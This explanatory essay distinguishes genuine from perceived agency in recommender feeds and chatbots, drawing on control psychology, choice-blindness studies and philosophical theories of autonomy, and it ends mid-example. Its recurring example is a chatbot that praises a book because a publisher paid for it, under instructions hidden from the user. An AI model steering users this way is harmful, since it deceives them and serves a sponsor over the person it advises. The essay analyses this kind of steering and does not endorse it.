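# Genuine and Perceived Agency in the Use of Recommender and Persuasive AI Systems

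## What is the difference between having control and feeling in control?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, usually by predicting how the user will respond. Social media feeds, video sites and online shops use such systems. A conversational assistant, or chatbot, uses a large language model to advise, write or recommend in dialogue. People who use either usually have perceived agency, the feeling that they choose for themselves. A person has genuine agency when her own reasons and values guide the choice and her actions affect the outcome, whether or not she feels in control.

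Suppose a reader asks a chatbot for a novel to take on holiday. The chatbot lists five and writes most warmly about one, a family saga. She asks whether it drags, reads that the pace picks up after the first few chapters, and buys it. She feels that she chose the book, but she does not know that its publisher paid for the praise.

She is largely right to feel in control, because she did control the outcome. She would have received a different title if she had picked one, and she was free to buy nothing. But her motive may not have been her own. She wanted this novel rather than the other four because of praise that served the publisher, which she mistook for disinterested advice. Genuine agency therefore has two parts, control over the outcome and ownership of the motive, and a person can have one without the other.

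Psychologists have long distinguished having control from believing that one has it. Skinner (1996), in *A guide to constructs of control*, analysed more than 100 terms from the field and distinguished objective control, subjective control and experiences of control. Cramer, Nickels and DeBlock (2023), in *Perceived Control in Multiple Option Scenarios*, treat actual control as making a difference to the outcome. They gave almost 500 undergraduates scenarios in which the goal was to get a short period of time. The options led either to the same period (AA) or to different ones (AB), and the students did not know how long any of them was. Choosing in an AA scenario gives no control, since the outcome is the same either way, while choosing in an AB scenario does affect the outcome. But someone who doesn't know which option is shorter can't deliberately choose it, so genuine agency requires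 more than making a difference.

It is harder to tell whether the motive is the reader's own, and philosophical theories of autonomy disagree about what that requires. A rough test is whether she would stand by her purchase after learning of the payment. If she loves family sagas and the description was accurate, she may well stand by it.

Genuine and perceived agency can combine in four ways:

| | Feels in control | Does not feel in control |
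|---|---|---|
| Has control | A cook salts a soup to taste. | A tenant turns up the thermostat, notices nothing for an hour and decides that it is a dummy. It works, but the radiators are slow. |
| Lacks control | A lift passenger presses a "door close" button that the building's managers have disconnected. | An airline passenger receives a middle seat at check-in and knows that she had no say. |

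Buttons that do nothing are apparently common. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (Moore, 2016) cites a survey of pedestrian crossings in New York, which found that timers, not the buttons, change the lights at most of them. Engineers and psychologists use the term "placebo control" for a device that appears to work but does nothing.

The lift passenger and the reader with her novel both feel more agency than they have, but for opposite reasons. The passenger's motive for pressing the button is entirely his own, but the button is disconnected, so pressing it does nothing. The reader gets the book she chose, but a publisher helped create her wish to buy it. Reconnecting the button would solve the passenger's problem, while solving the reader's would require something like disclosing the payment.

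### How a recommender system works

Most large recommenders begin by gathering candidates. A video site holds too many videos for any system to compare carefully on each visit, so a fast, rough method narrows them down first. This step reduces billions of videos on YouTube to hundreds or thousands, according to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*.

The social network X (2026) has published the code for its "For You" feed, with a description of each stage. The feed draws on recent posts from accounts the user follows and on posts from everyone else. To find posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, a model turns the user's history into a list of numbers and each post into another list, then retrieves the posts whose numbers most closely match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked accounts, and posts containing muted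 words.

Prediction comes next. For every remaining post, a neural network of the type that also underlies chatbots estimates the probability of fifteen responses. The user might like the post, reply to it, share it, expand its photo or simply linger on it. She might also press "not interested", mute or block the author, or report the post. The system combines these estimates into one number:

score = Σ (weightᵢ × probability of responseᵢ)

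Likes, reposts and shares carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. After some adjustments, such as lowering the scores of posts from an author who keeps appearing, the posts with the highest scores go to the top. A separate module inserts the advertisements.

In an invented example, a feed gives a like a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a mute −30. A provocative post has predicted probabilities of 0.10 for a like, 0.05 for a reply and 0.01 for a mute, so it scores 0.10 + 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.30. A friend's holiday photo has probabilities of 0.20, 0.01 and 0.002, so it scores 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.24. The provocative post ranks higher, although the user is half as likely to like it and five times as likely to mute its author. If the company cuts the weight of a reply to 2, the provocative post scores −0.10 and the photo 0.16, so the photo ranks higher. The user's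 behaviour shapes the probabilities, but the company sets the weights and can reorder her feed without any change in what she does. Google's *Scoring*, a page from the same course for developers, warns that the scoring function needs to be chosen carefully because of click-bait and overly long content.

The system then adds the user's responses to her history and uses the updated history to make its next predictions. Some responses are implicit signals, which are behaviour the system interprets, such as watch time or a pause in scrolling. Explicit signals are deliberate instructions, such as pressing "Not Interested" or muting a word. A like falls between the two, since people often mean it for the author rather than the ranking software.

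Implicit signals such as clicks are plentiful but ambiguous. People click more on items at the top, so a click reflects the system's earlier ranking as well as the user's taste. Google advises developers to correct for this, for instance by scoring every candidate as if it held the top position. *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that can result, in which the system infers preferences from past behaviour, ranks accordingly, and prompts more of the same behaviour. The paper also notes that what people say they want from a feed can differ from what the system infers from their clicks.

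### What changes when the system talks

A user can tell a conversational assistant what she wants, such as a novel under 300 pages, with no murders, for someone who disliked the last prize-winner. Wu and colleagues count this as a real gain in explicit control, because the system relies less on traces of her behaviour. Dialogue takes more effort, though, and they think it suits a search for a particular item better than it does casual browsing.

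Dialogue also lets a single assistant do work that an ordinary shop page divides among several parties. On the page, the platform ranks the books, publishers write the blurbs, other customers write the reviews, and rival titles stay in view. An assistant can select the five novels, describe them, leave out the rest, and answer the reader's doubt about the pace in terms that fit her question. The company that runs it can also give it instructions beforehand that she does not see. If those instructions serve a sponsor's interest, they can influence the selection, the description and the argument together, and she has no independent blurb or review beside the answer to compare it with.

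Steering is any influence, hidden or open, that moves a user toward an option the system or its owner favours. A feed steers mainly by where it places options. An assistant can do this too, and can also argue for an option. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) separates these two methods in an experiment with sponsored books. Steering is not necessarily wrong, and people may welcome it, as most customers probably do when a bookseller presses her favourite novel on them.

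### The sense of agency and the illusion of control

Psychologists call feeling in control the "sense of agency", which Moore defines as the feeling of control over actions and their consequences. He separates the low-level background feeling that accompanies any voluntary movement from the explicit judgment that "I did that". The judgment draws on beliefs and context as well as bodily signals, so someone alone in a room may conclude that she caused an unexpected event even though it did not feel like her doing.

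One influential theory, which Moore traces to the psychologist Daniel Wegner, holds that people feel they caused an action when they intended it beforehand, the action matched the intention, and they noticed no other plausible cause. The reader's purchase meets all three conditions, and it would also meet them if no publisher had paid, because the payment is hidden from her. She therefore cannot tell from her feeling of authorship whether a publisher paid.

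Most experiments in this field study movements and their effects, such as a key press that produces a tone. Kong (2026) argues in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* that these experiments leave out the sense of having made the decision, and proposes three levels: deciding, acting, and causing an outcome. "I chose this option" is a different experience from "I made the light turn on". The distinction fits the two parts of genuine agency fairly well, and the sense of deciding matters most for the novel.

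The classic evidence that people misjudge their control comes from lotteries. *The Illusion of Control* (Langer, 1975) defined the illusion as an expectation of personal success higher than the objective odds warrant. Langer predicted that it would appear when a game of chance has features of a game of skill, namely choice, competition, familiarity or involvement. *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) summarises her best-known experiment, in which office workers could buy a $1 lottery ticket bearing a picture of a football player. Twenty-seven picked their own ticket, and the experimenter chose for the other 26. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. Those who had picked their own asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96.

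Another of the experiments varied how involved participants were. They learned the three numbers on their lottery ticket either over successive days or all at once, and could then swap it for a ticket in a lottery with obviously better odds. Of those who learned their numbers over successive days, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of the others.

The claim about choice has not held up well. A 2015 post on a statistics blog, *the illusion of the illusion of control*, quotes Kühberger, Perner, Schulte and Leingruber, who in 1995 reported four failed experimental attempts to replicate Langer's finding and a related one. A high asking price also does not prove that the seller expects to win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out that she may like the player on her card, or dread seeing the ticket win after she sells it.

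They ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people. In the first, participants who chose their own lottery numbers rated their chance of winning at 5.49 on a nine-point scale, and those given random numbers rated theirs at 5.45. When a difference did appear in later experiments, the false belief had come before the choice. Some people already thought that one of several equivalent boxes was more likely to hold the prize, and picked it. Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, repeated the last of these experiments with 3,064 people. Of those who chose a box, 22.0% gave unequal odds to three equal boxes, compared with 22.2% of those who received a box at random. Superstitious people were more likely to give unequal odds. Clark and Wohl accept that choosing by itself changes very little, but add that choice was only one of several factors in Langer's account.

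Early luck may increase people's sense of control more than having a choice does. In a 1975 study by Langer and Roth, people who won most of their first coin tosses rated their guessing skill more highly than people who won later, although everyone won exactly half. *Outcome sequences and illusion of control* (Eben, Chen and colleagues, 2022) repeated the study online with 289 people and found a smaller effect. Early winners remembered about one and a half more correct guesses out of 30 than late winners did, the only one of five such comparisons that was statistically significant after correction.

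The reader's mistake was believing, before she chose her novel, that the chatbot had no stake in her choice. Picking one title out of five therefore probably did not itself mislead her.

### Errors in both directions

Lottery experiments can reveal only overestimates of control, because participants have no control to underestimate. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, also tested people who had a great deal of control. According to Collins (2016), in an essay also titled *The illusion of the illusion of control*, participants clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen, and the click worked 0%, 15%, 85% or 100% of the time. They overestimated their control at 0% and 15%, underestimated it at 85%, and judged it accurately only at 100%. The paper should be read with caution because Gino handled all its data files, according to Moore's statement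 on Many Co-Authors, a site where Gino's collaborators record who handled the data in their joint papers. Moore also reports that a direct replication of the second of the paper's three studies largely reproduced the original result.

Too much confidence can lead people to choose badly, as it did for the participants who refused the better lottery. Clark and Wohl describe slot machines with a "stopper" button that seems to brake the reels, although the machine determines the result when the spin starts. Someone who feels fully in charge of a feed or a conversation has little reason to look for a sponsor, compare another source or change a setting. But an illusion of control is not always harmful. Patients with panic disorder who breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide had fewer symptoms when they had a dial that researchers said could reduce the gas, even though it did nothing.

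Underestimating users' control also does harm. The family saga may have been the right book for the reader, and she would have missed it if she rejected whatever a chatbot recommended. Lawmakers who assume that every recommendation overrides the user's will could restrict services that people understand and want. And a user who has decided that the algorithm ignores her may never mute a word, although X's published design filters out posts containing muted words before the ranking stage.

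## How far can a person's sense of having chosen be trusted?

Wegner's theory treats the feeling of having chosen as a conclusion that people draw from clues, much as they conclude that one billiard ball has set another rolling, even though the feeling seems to come directly from the choice. These clues can mislead, so a person may feel that she did something she did not do, or that she had no part in something she did.

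### How the feeling of authorship arises

*Apparent Mental Causation* (Wegner and Wheatley, 1999) names three conditions for feeling that one's thought caused an act: priority (the thought comes just before the act), consistency (the thought fits the act) and exclusivity (no other cause is apparent). In its example, a person in a park on a windless day thinks that a branch is about to move, and then it does. If this happened twice, she would begin to feel that she was moving the branch. She would lose the feeling if the branch moved before she thought of it, if something else moved instead, or if she noticed a lumberjack at the tree.

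A well-timed suggestion can meet all three, as the chatbot's praise did for the reader who bought the family saga. A placebo control can produce the same feeling if the user clicks it and then happens to get the result they wanted.

Exclusivity is the hardest condition for a suggestion to meet, because the reader can see that the chatbot brought up the novel. Wegner and Wheatley think a lack of exclusivity also explains why hypnotised people lose their sense of will, since after many instructions their own thoughts seem like echoes of the hypnotist's. If so, an insistent assistant would weaken the user's sense of having chosen, while one that answers her questions and leaves the last step to her would preserve it.

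To test priority, Wegner and Wheatley ran an experiment with 51 undergraduates. Each sat opposite a confederate, a member of the research team posing as another student, and both rested their fingers on a small board fixed to a computer mouse. They moved a cursor together around a picture of about 50 small objects and stopped it every 30 seconds or so. The student wore headphones and heard music, which was the signal to stop, and a word that often named one of the objects. On four trials, the confederate secretly forced the cursor to stop on the named object. The student heard the object's name 30 seconds, five seconds or one second before the stop, or one second after it.

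Students rated these forced stops as more intentional when they heard the word one or five seconds beforehand than when they heard it much earlier or after the stop. Hearing a word did not bring their free stops noticeably closer to the object it named, so the students probably had not helped to produce the forced ones.

This is modest evidence. The confederate often failed to force the stop, which left between 27 and 40 usable ratings at each interval, and only eight students had usable ratings at all four. Two people were also moving the same mouse, which makes it unusually hard to know who did what. Wegner and Wheatley accept that the real and apparent causes of action probably match some of the time.

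People also make the opposite mistake, attributing their own actions to someone else. In experiments by Wegner and Fuller, which the same paper describes, participants answered easy yes-or-no questions by pressing keys while a confederate's fingers rested on theirs. They were supposed to sense the confederate's unconscious movements and answer for her, but she could not hear the questions. Participants answered 87% of the questions correctly, yet credited the confederate with 37% of the influence on the answers.

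### Measuring the feeling

Most researchers measure perceived agency with self-report scales. Wegner and Wheatley's students marked a point on a line from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop", which the researchers converted to a percentage. With such scales, researchers can ask directly about the experience, but the answers depend on the wording and on what people believe about the situation. A person can both allow a stop and intend it, so a student who was already heading for the swan might reasonably mark the middle. The students' average ratings barely differed between forced stops (52%) and stops they were free to make (56%).

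Intentional binding, the perceived shortening of the time between a voluntary act and its effect, is an indirect measure of the sense of control. In an experiment that Patrick Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras published in 2002, participants watched a fast-moving clock hand, pressed a key when they liked and heard a tone a quarter of a second later. They then reported where the hand had been at the press or at the tone. They placed the press later and the tone earlier than when either occurred alone. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch, the twitch and the tone seemed further apart instead. Because participants do not have to say whether they felt in control, they have less opportunity to give the answer that sounds sensible.

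Critics doubt that binding measures agency at all. Marc Buehner reported in 2012 that the interval also seems shorter when a machine presses the key, which suggests that people perceive any cause and its effect as closer in time than they are. Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues found a similar shortening in 2019 when people in virtual reality only watched a virtual hand press a button. In 2014, John Dewey and Günther Knoblich found no reliable correlation between binding and people's ratings of their own agency. Binding also concerns events a fraction of a second apart, so it is little help in judging whether someone who spent ten minutes choosing a novel felt that she had decided.

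### Reasons that leave out a cause

People asked why they chose something usually give reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described asking 52 passers-by at a stall which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, almost everyone said it had not.

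In another of their studies, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and were later asked to name things such as a detergent. Learning the pairs raised the frequency of the answers the pairs were meant to prompt, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason, but said that Tide was the best-known brand or that they liked the box. Other students watched a film while a power saw ran outside. More than half said the noise had lowered their ratings of the film, though it had no detectable effect.

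Nisbett and Wilson list several weaknesses in these studies. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Position may also have been only one of several causes, so a shopper who named another cause was not necessarily wrong. A philosophical article, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), objects that sceptics confuse the psychological causes of a decision with the act of deciding. On that view, a shopper could know that she was comparing stockings and choosing a pair without knowing what caused her to choose that pair.

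The stockings are also a poor test of whether an outside influence can override someone's values. The pairs were identical, so the shopper had no good reason to prefer one to another. She was wrong about their quality and about why she chose the last pair she looked at, but that pair was no worse than the others.

### Choice blindness

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has swapped what one chose for something else. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% when swaps they mentioned in interviews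 afterwards are included. Of those who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have spotted such a swap.

Many people justified the wrong face with as much confidence, detail and emotion as when they explained a real choice. Some cited features that only the swapped-in face had. Psychologists call such sincere but false accounts of one's reasons confabulation. Other explanations fitted only the face originally chosen. One person praised a woman's smile, although the woman in the photograph on the table looked solemn.

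Choices between strangers' faces matter little, so Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, tested the same trick on political opinions before Sweden's 2010 election. Volunteers rated their agreement with 12 statements about issues that divided the left and right coalitions, such as raising petrol taxes. For 113 of them, the experimenter secretly stuck a strip of altered answers over the originals, then asked them to explain some of the new ones. They corrected 22% of the altered answers they discussed, and almost all of them said they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. The experimenter then added up the answers, and 92% of the volunteers accepted a total that put them in the opposite camp.

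Participants' voting intentions also moved towards the false result, by an average of 16 millimetres on a 100-millimetre line, compared with about 2 millimetres in a control group. Hall and colleagues conclude that 48% were open to switching coalitions, but that figure includes the 12% who were undecided both before and after. Ten per cent switched sides and 19% became undecided. The researchers measured these changes within minutes, so nobody knows how many participants would have voted differently.

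An Argentine team could not reproduce the change in voting intentions. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, used a similar trick on 56 people in Buenos Aires before the 2015 presidential election. They missed 60% of the altered answers they discussed, but none who favoured a candidate switched. Some said they had strong feelings against the other party, and others said the questions had not covered what they really believed. In an online version that 3,106 people completed, 5% of those with altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

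Swaps may also affect later choices between faces or objects. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) cites earlier studies in which people liked a rejected option more a few seconds after receiving it as their own choice. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback about their survey answers made voters see themselves as more open to rival candidates, "at least momentarily". If someone takes a position more seriously because she wrongly believes she has already endorsed it, the swap has begun to affect her motives as well as the outcome.

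### Choosing between chatbot answers

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested for choice blindness in people judging which of two chatbot answers is better. Many people now do this task for pay, and companies train chatbots partly on their judgments. Wu, a researcher at Cambridge's business school, recruited 50 people online and gave each of them 20 pairs of answers to compare. After some of the choices, Wu showed the participant a single answer on a new page, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a justification. Four times per person, 200 times in all, the answer shown was the one the participant had rejected.

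Participants failed to report 91% of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. One participant had chosen an explanation of why the name Lucifer is linked to the morning star. The next page showed a rival answer that called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon, and the participant praised this answer as "specific and accurate".

Wu also examined which answer each justification was about:

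| What the participant wrote | Justifications | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Said that the answer on the page was not the one chosen | 18 | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Described the answer originally chosen | 69 | Praise for detail about Columbus's aims, found only in the original |
| Described the swapped-in answer | 42 | Praise for a list of steps, found only in the swapped-in answer |
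| Described neither in particular | 71 | "Good response. I like it" |

The 69 justifications that matched the original choice make the headline figure harder to interpret. Wu takes them as a sign of implicit memory. The participants may also have written from memory without reading the new page closely, in which case they overlooked the page but still knew what they preferred. In 42 of the 200 cases, participants clearly confabulated, defending the substitute by citing its own features.

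Several features of the study probably made swaps easy to miss. The texts were unfamiliar, the choices had no consequences for the participants, and the rejected answer was no longer on screen for comparison. Many preferences may have been weak to begin with, since participants agreed with the data set's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The criterion for detection was also strict, because criticising the displayed answer did not count unless the participant said it was the wrong one. Language models did the initial coding of the justifications, and Wu acknowledges that having people check a sample would strengthen it.

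Wu argues that such unstable preferences could spoil the training of chatbots. In a separate experiment, Wu trained reward models, which are programs that learn to score answers as people would, on a standard data set with some of the labels reversed. Reversing between a sixth and a third of the labels, depending on the model, halved the average gap between the model's scores for preferred and rejected answers. The models' accuracy on a standard test fell much less. But the first experiment does not show that people mislabel answers at anything like that rate, because participants clicked on the answer they preferred before the swap, and a company would have recorded that click.

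### Noticing without saying so

People who say nothing when their choice is swapped for another may still have noticed. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose between photographs on a computer and swapped eight of each person's choices. The picture stayed on screen for five seconds before participants explained their choice, and they objected to 56% of the swaps. Afterwards the researchers revealed the trick, showed participants all the pairs again and asked which had been swapped. Participants identified 84% of the swaps, with fewer than one false alarm each.

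Ten of the 41 participants had never objected to a swapped picture, yet on average they identified almost seven of their eight swaps. Nine of the ten said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for them. People may therefore give fluent justifications out of politeness or a wish to get on with the task.

Seeing both pictures again might have helped people work out what they had missed at the time. The researchers also recorded participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. Pupils widened more after a swap than after a genuine choice, even when the participant said nothing. For swaps that participants neither reported nor identified later, the widening was not statistically significant, but there were only 16 such trials with usable recordings. Some participants may really have missed these swaps.

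Johansson and colleagues found far less hidden awareness, perhaps partly because they asked only participants who had first said they noticed something odd to pick out the swapped faces, whereas Grassi and colleagues asked everyone. A card trick is also harder to doubt than a computer, which people expect to make mistakes.

People can also be partly aware that an answer has been altered. In the Argentine online study, people who did not ask to correct an altered answer still expressed less confidence in it (74 out of 100) than in genuine answers of similar strength (80).

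### When the feeling is more reliable

People are less likely to accept a swap when their original preference was strong. Rieznik and colleagues found that people online corrected only about a quarter of the altered answers when their original opinion was mild, and that the rate rose by more than 40 percentage points as opinions got stronger. Part of this increase may come from the design, which moved every altered answer to just across the midpoint. Answers that expressed strong opinions therefore moved further, which could have made the change easier to see. In the experiment with photographs, people were also more likely to object when they had been confident in their choice.

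How politically committed people say they are is a poorer guide to whether they will notice that their answers have been changed. In Sweden, people who described themselves as politically engaged or certain corrected no more altered answers than anyone else. Noticing seems to depend instead on how much someone cares about the particular issue. In Argentina, government supporters were better at catching changes to their answers on welfare and the economy, while opposition voters were better at catching changes on corruption.

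These experiments give good reason to doubt people's explanations of their choices, but a choice can be a person's own even if her explanation leaves out one of its causes. Someone who buys an umbrella because it is raining may have noticed it only because the shop put it by the door. She might not mention the display if asked why she bought it, but she did buy it to stay dry. In the face experiment, the participant's first choice was also her own. The card trick then took away her control over which face she received, though she usually still felt she had it.

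People also check outcomes less carefully when they have no reason to expect a trick. Johansson and colleagues had "no doubt" that most participants would have spotted the swaps immediately if asked to look for them. A customer who asks a chatbot to suggest a novel isn't usually looking for a swapped or sponsored suggestion, and it takes separate experiments to find out whether she would notice one.

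## What makes a choice a person's own?

People often leave out a cause when they explain their choices, so a person's sincere belief that she chose for herself doesn't prove that she did. Philosophers have proposed other tests of autonomy, which means governing one's life by one's own reasons and values. They disagree most about desires that someone else helped create.

Suppose a woman opens a video app most evenings to look for recipes. One night in January, a clip of a man repairing a mantel clock appears between two recipes, and she watches it to the end. More clock clips follow. By December she watches clock repair more than cooking, owns three broken clocks and can explain what an escapement does. She asks herself whether this is a good way to spend her evenings and decides that it is. If the company had given watch time slightly less weight in its ranking formula, she would not have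 seen the first clip and would have no interest in clocks.

A viewer has plenty of freedom if nobody stops her from watching something else or closing the app. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes freedom, the ability to act without constraint, from autonomy, which concerns the desires that move a person to act. It divides the usual conditions for autonomy into competency conditions, which cover abilities such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity conditions, which cover whether the desires are really the person's own. Someone can be autonomous in general but not in one habit, like a smoker who runs the rest of her life well but cannot give up cigarettes.

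### Endorsing a desire

In a 1971 essay, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people differ from other animals in having desires about their own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as watch a video. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a first-order desire. A person has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act.

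Frankfurt compared drug addicts who have the same craving. The unwilling addict wants not to act on the craving, and when he does, he takes the drug against his will. The "wanton" addict does not care which of his desires he acts on. The willing addict is glad to have the craving and would try to restore it if it faded. As Scanlon explains, Frankfurt thinks the willing addict takes the drug freely and is responsible for doing so, but lacks free will because it is only a coincidence that he acts on the desire he wants to act on.

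On Frankfurt's account, the viewer's taste for clock repair is her own because she wants to watch it and is glad that she wants to. The ranking formula doesn't change this, and the taste would still be her own if she couldn't stop watching, provided she didn't object to that.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) calls accounts of this kind "coherentist" because they require a person's motive to fit her own point of view. Gary Watson locates that point of view in her judgments about what is worth doing, and Michael Bratman adds her longer-term plans. If the viewer had planned to spend those evenings finishing a degree, the same hobby might fail Bratman's test even if the viewer was content with it.

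Gerald Dworkin's early account was close to Frankfurt's. It required a person to identify with her desires after critical reflection, without influences that make the identification alien to her. But "identify" is ambiguous. If it only means admitting that a desire is part of oneself, people can identify with an addiction. If it means approving of the desire, the test excludes too much, since a man who loves trashy reality shows and thinks a little less of himself for it has a taste that is still his own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, this is partly why Dworkin stopped requiring identification and asked only that a person be able to raise the question of whether she identifies with her desires. The viewer has that capacity, since she raised the question in December.

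### How the desire arose

On these accounts, a person's present attitude to her desire matters a great deal, and the desire's history matters little or not at all. In *Autonomy and Personal History*, Christman (1991) objects that brainwashers could give someone a perfectly coherent set of desires. Looking at her whole life would not help, because manipulators could make that coherent too.

Christman therefore examines how the desire developed. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) quotes three conditions from his account. First, the person did not resist the desire's development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had. Second, her lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection was minimally rational and free of self-deception. Minimal rationality requires only that her beliefs not obviously contradict one another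 and that her preferences not run in a circle.

In January the viewer paid no attention to how her taste was developing, so whether it is her own depends on how she would have reacted if someone had shown her which clips the feed was adding and why. If she would not have minded and would have kept watching, the taste is hers. But if she watched most of the clips at one in the morning, too tired to think about what she was doing, her lack of resistance is weaker evidence that the taste is hers.

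It is hard to know which of these is true, because by December she loves clocks and is no longer a neutral judge of how she would have reacted in January. Christman's conditions make the question meaningful, but we may not be able to answer it by asking her.

Mele points out that the rationality condition covers only past reflection. A person can acquire a desire in an acceptable way and still lose control of it later, as the viewer would if she now judged that she should sleep but kept watching anyway. Christman told Mele in correspondence that he also wanted to require minimal rationality in the present.

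Mikhail Valdman argues in *Autonomy, History, and the Origins of Our Desires* that the origin of a desire does not matter, but that the person must at some point have engaged with it in the right way, by deliberating and deciding that it is worth keeping and acting on. The viewer did that in December. But many people have never deliberated about whether to go on liking the sea, and it would be odd to say that the liking is not theirs. *Autonomy and History*, a reply to Valdman, makes this kind of objection to both views, arguing that many autonomous desires lack a proper origin, deliberate engagement, or both.

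### Reasons, options and other people

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed their account of reasons-responsiveness mainly as a theory of moral responsibility. They consider the process that actually produces an action, such as deliberation or habit, and ask whether it would respond to good reasons for acting differently, though not necessarily every time.

Suppose the viewer reads that the luminous paint she is scraping off an old dial may contain radium. If she would stop scraping, and would also put her phone down the night before an exam, she has the kind of control Fischer and Ravizza describe. If autoplay keeps her watching until two in the morning no matter what she has to do the next day, she lacks that control, even if she is glad to have the hobby.

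*Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola, 2023) calls accounts of this kind "externalist" because other people can partly check whether a person meets the conditions. Frankfurt's account is "internalist" because it depends on how the person's own attitudes fit together. An externalist account can explain what is wrong with a compulsion that a person is content to have, but it also raises the question of whose reasons count. An intelligent woman who spends her evenings repairing clocks doesn't fail to govern herself just because a neighbour thinks those evenings are wasted. Christman similarly objects that requiring objectively good reasons would separate autonomy from the decisions and judgments of real people.

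Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), asked what makes a whole life autonomous, rather than a single desire. Penner, in *Taking Raz Seriously*, lists Raz's three conditions for autonomy: the mental capacity for it, an adequate number of significant options, and independence, or freedom from coercion and manipulation by others. Someone who meets these conditions can be part-author of her life.

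Raz imagined a man who falls into a pit and spends the rest of his life there. He has enough food, but his only choices are ones like when to eat and whether to scratch his ear. A million similar clips may differ about as little as his choices do, so the number of videos in a feed is a poor guide to whether a viewer has adequate options. The clock enthusiast has adequate options mainly because she can also cook, see friends or read. Her independence is harder to judge because philosophers disagree about what manipulation is.

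In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall thinks the requirement of adequate options is more demanding than people usually suppose. Wall also thinks a setting that supports autonomy needs some stability, which can conflict with enthusiasm for new technology. A feed could give one woman an interest in clocks while drawing so many people away from a local repair club that it closes. Judging the feed only by her new interest would miss the club's closure.

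Relational theorists think a person's standing with other people matters too. In *Personal Autonomy and Society*, Oshana (1998) argues against theories that consider only a person's psychology. The disagreement is clearest over slavery. Dworkin accepted that someone could autonomously be a slave if she identified with living at another person's command. Oshana's account rules this out because the master would still control her life.

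In *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, Baumann (2008) distinguishes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first, which hardly anyone denies, is that relationships help to cause and sustain autonomy. The second is that relationships are part of what autonomy is, so two people with identical minds could differ in autonomy because others relate to them differently. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar's collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000) includes work on both claims. Some writers in this tradition stress self-respect and self-trust, which other people can damage so badly that a person never forms her own point of view.

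The viewer's relevant relationship is with the company. Although it can change her feed without asking her, she can easily leave, so this power gives it little control over her life. But if she gave up her job to sell repair videos on the same app, the company could take away her income by changing the ranking weights, and she would have no say in it.

Critics worry that relational accounts invite paternalism. If a contented person can lack autonomy because of her circumstances, officials may feel entitled to overrule her. *Defending Relational Autonomy* (Humphries, 2025) defends Oshana's account against this charge. Judging that someone lacks autonomy does not by itself permit anyone to interfere with her, but people often cite autonomy as a reason not to interfere, so someone judged to lack it may lose some protection.

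| Account | Is the taste for clocks her own? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires | Yes | She keeps watching but wishes she had no desire to |
| Dworkin's revised account | Yes | The habit leaves her unable to ask whether she wants it |
| Christman's historical account | Probably | She would have resisted in January if she had seen what was happening |
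| Reasons-responsiveness | Yes, if she can stop for a good reason | She cannot stop even the night before an exam |
| Raz's three conditions | Probably | The company manipulated her, or she has few worthwhile alternatives |
| Oshana's relational account | Probably, since she can leave | The company gains real power over how she lives |

### When the approval is engineered

Mele later gave an example of implanted values that poses a particular problem for Frankfurt's view. Ann is a philosopher who works very long hours because she values her work above almost everything, an outlook she developed herself over many years. Beth is equally talented but cares about other things as well. Their dean, who wants more publications, has brainwashers implant Ann's values in Beth overnight and erase whatever competed with them. The next morning, Beth approves of her new life as wholeheartedly as Ann approves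 of hers.

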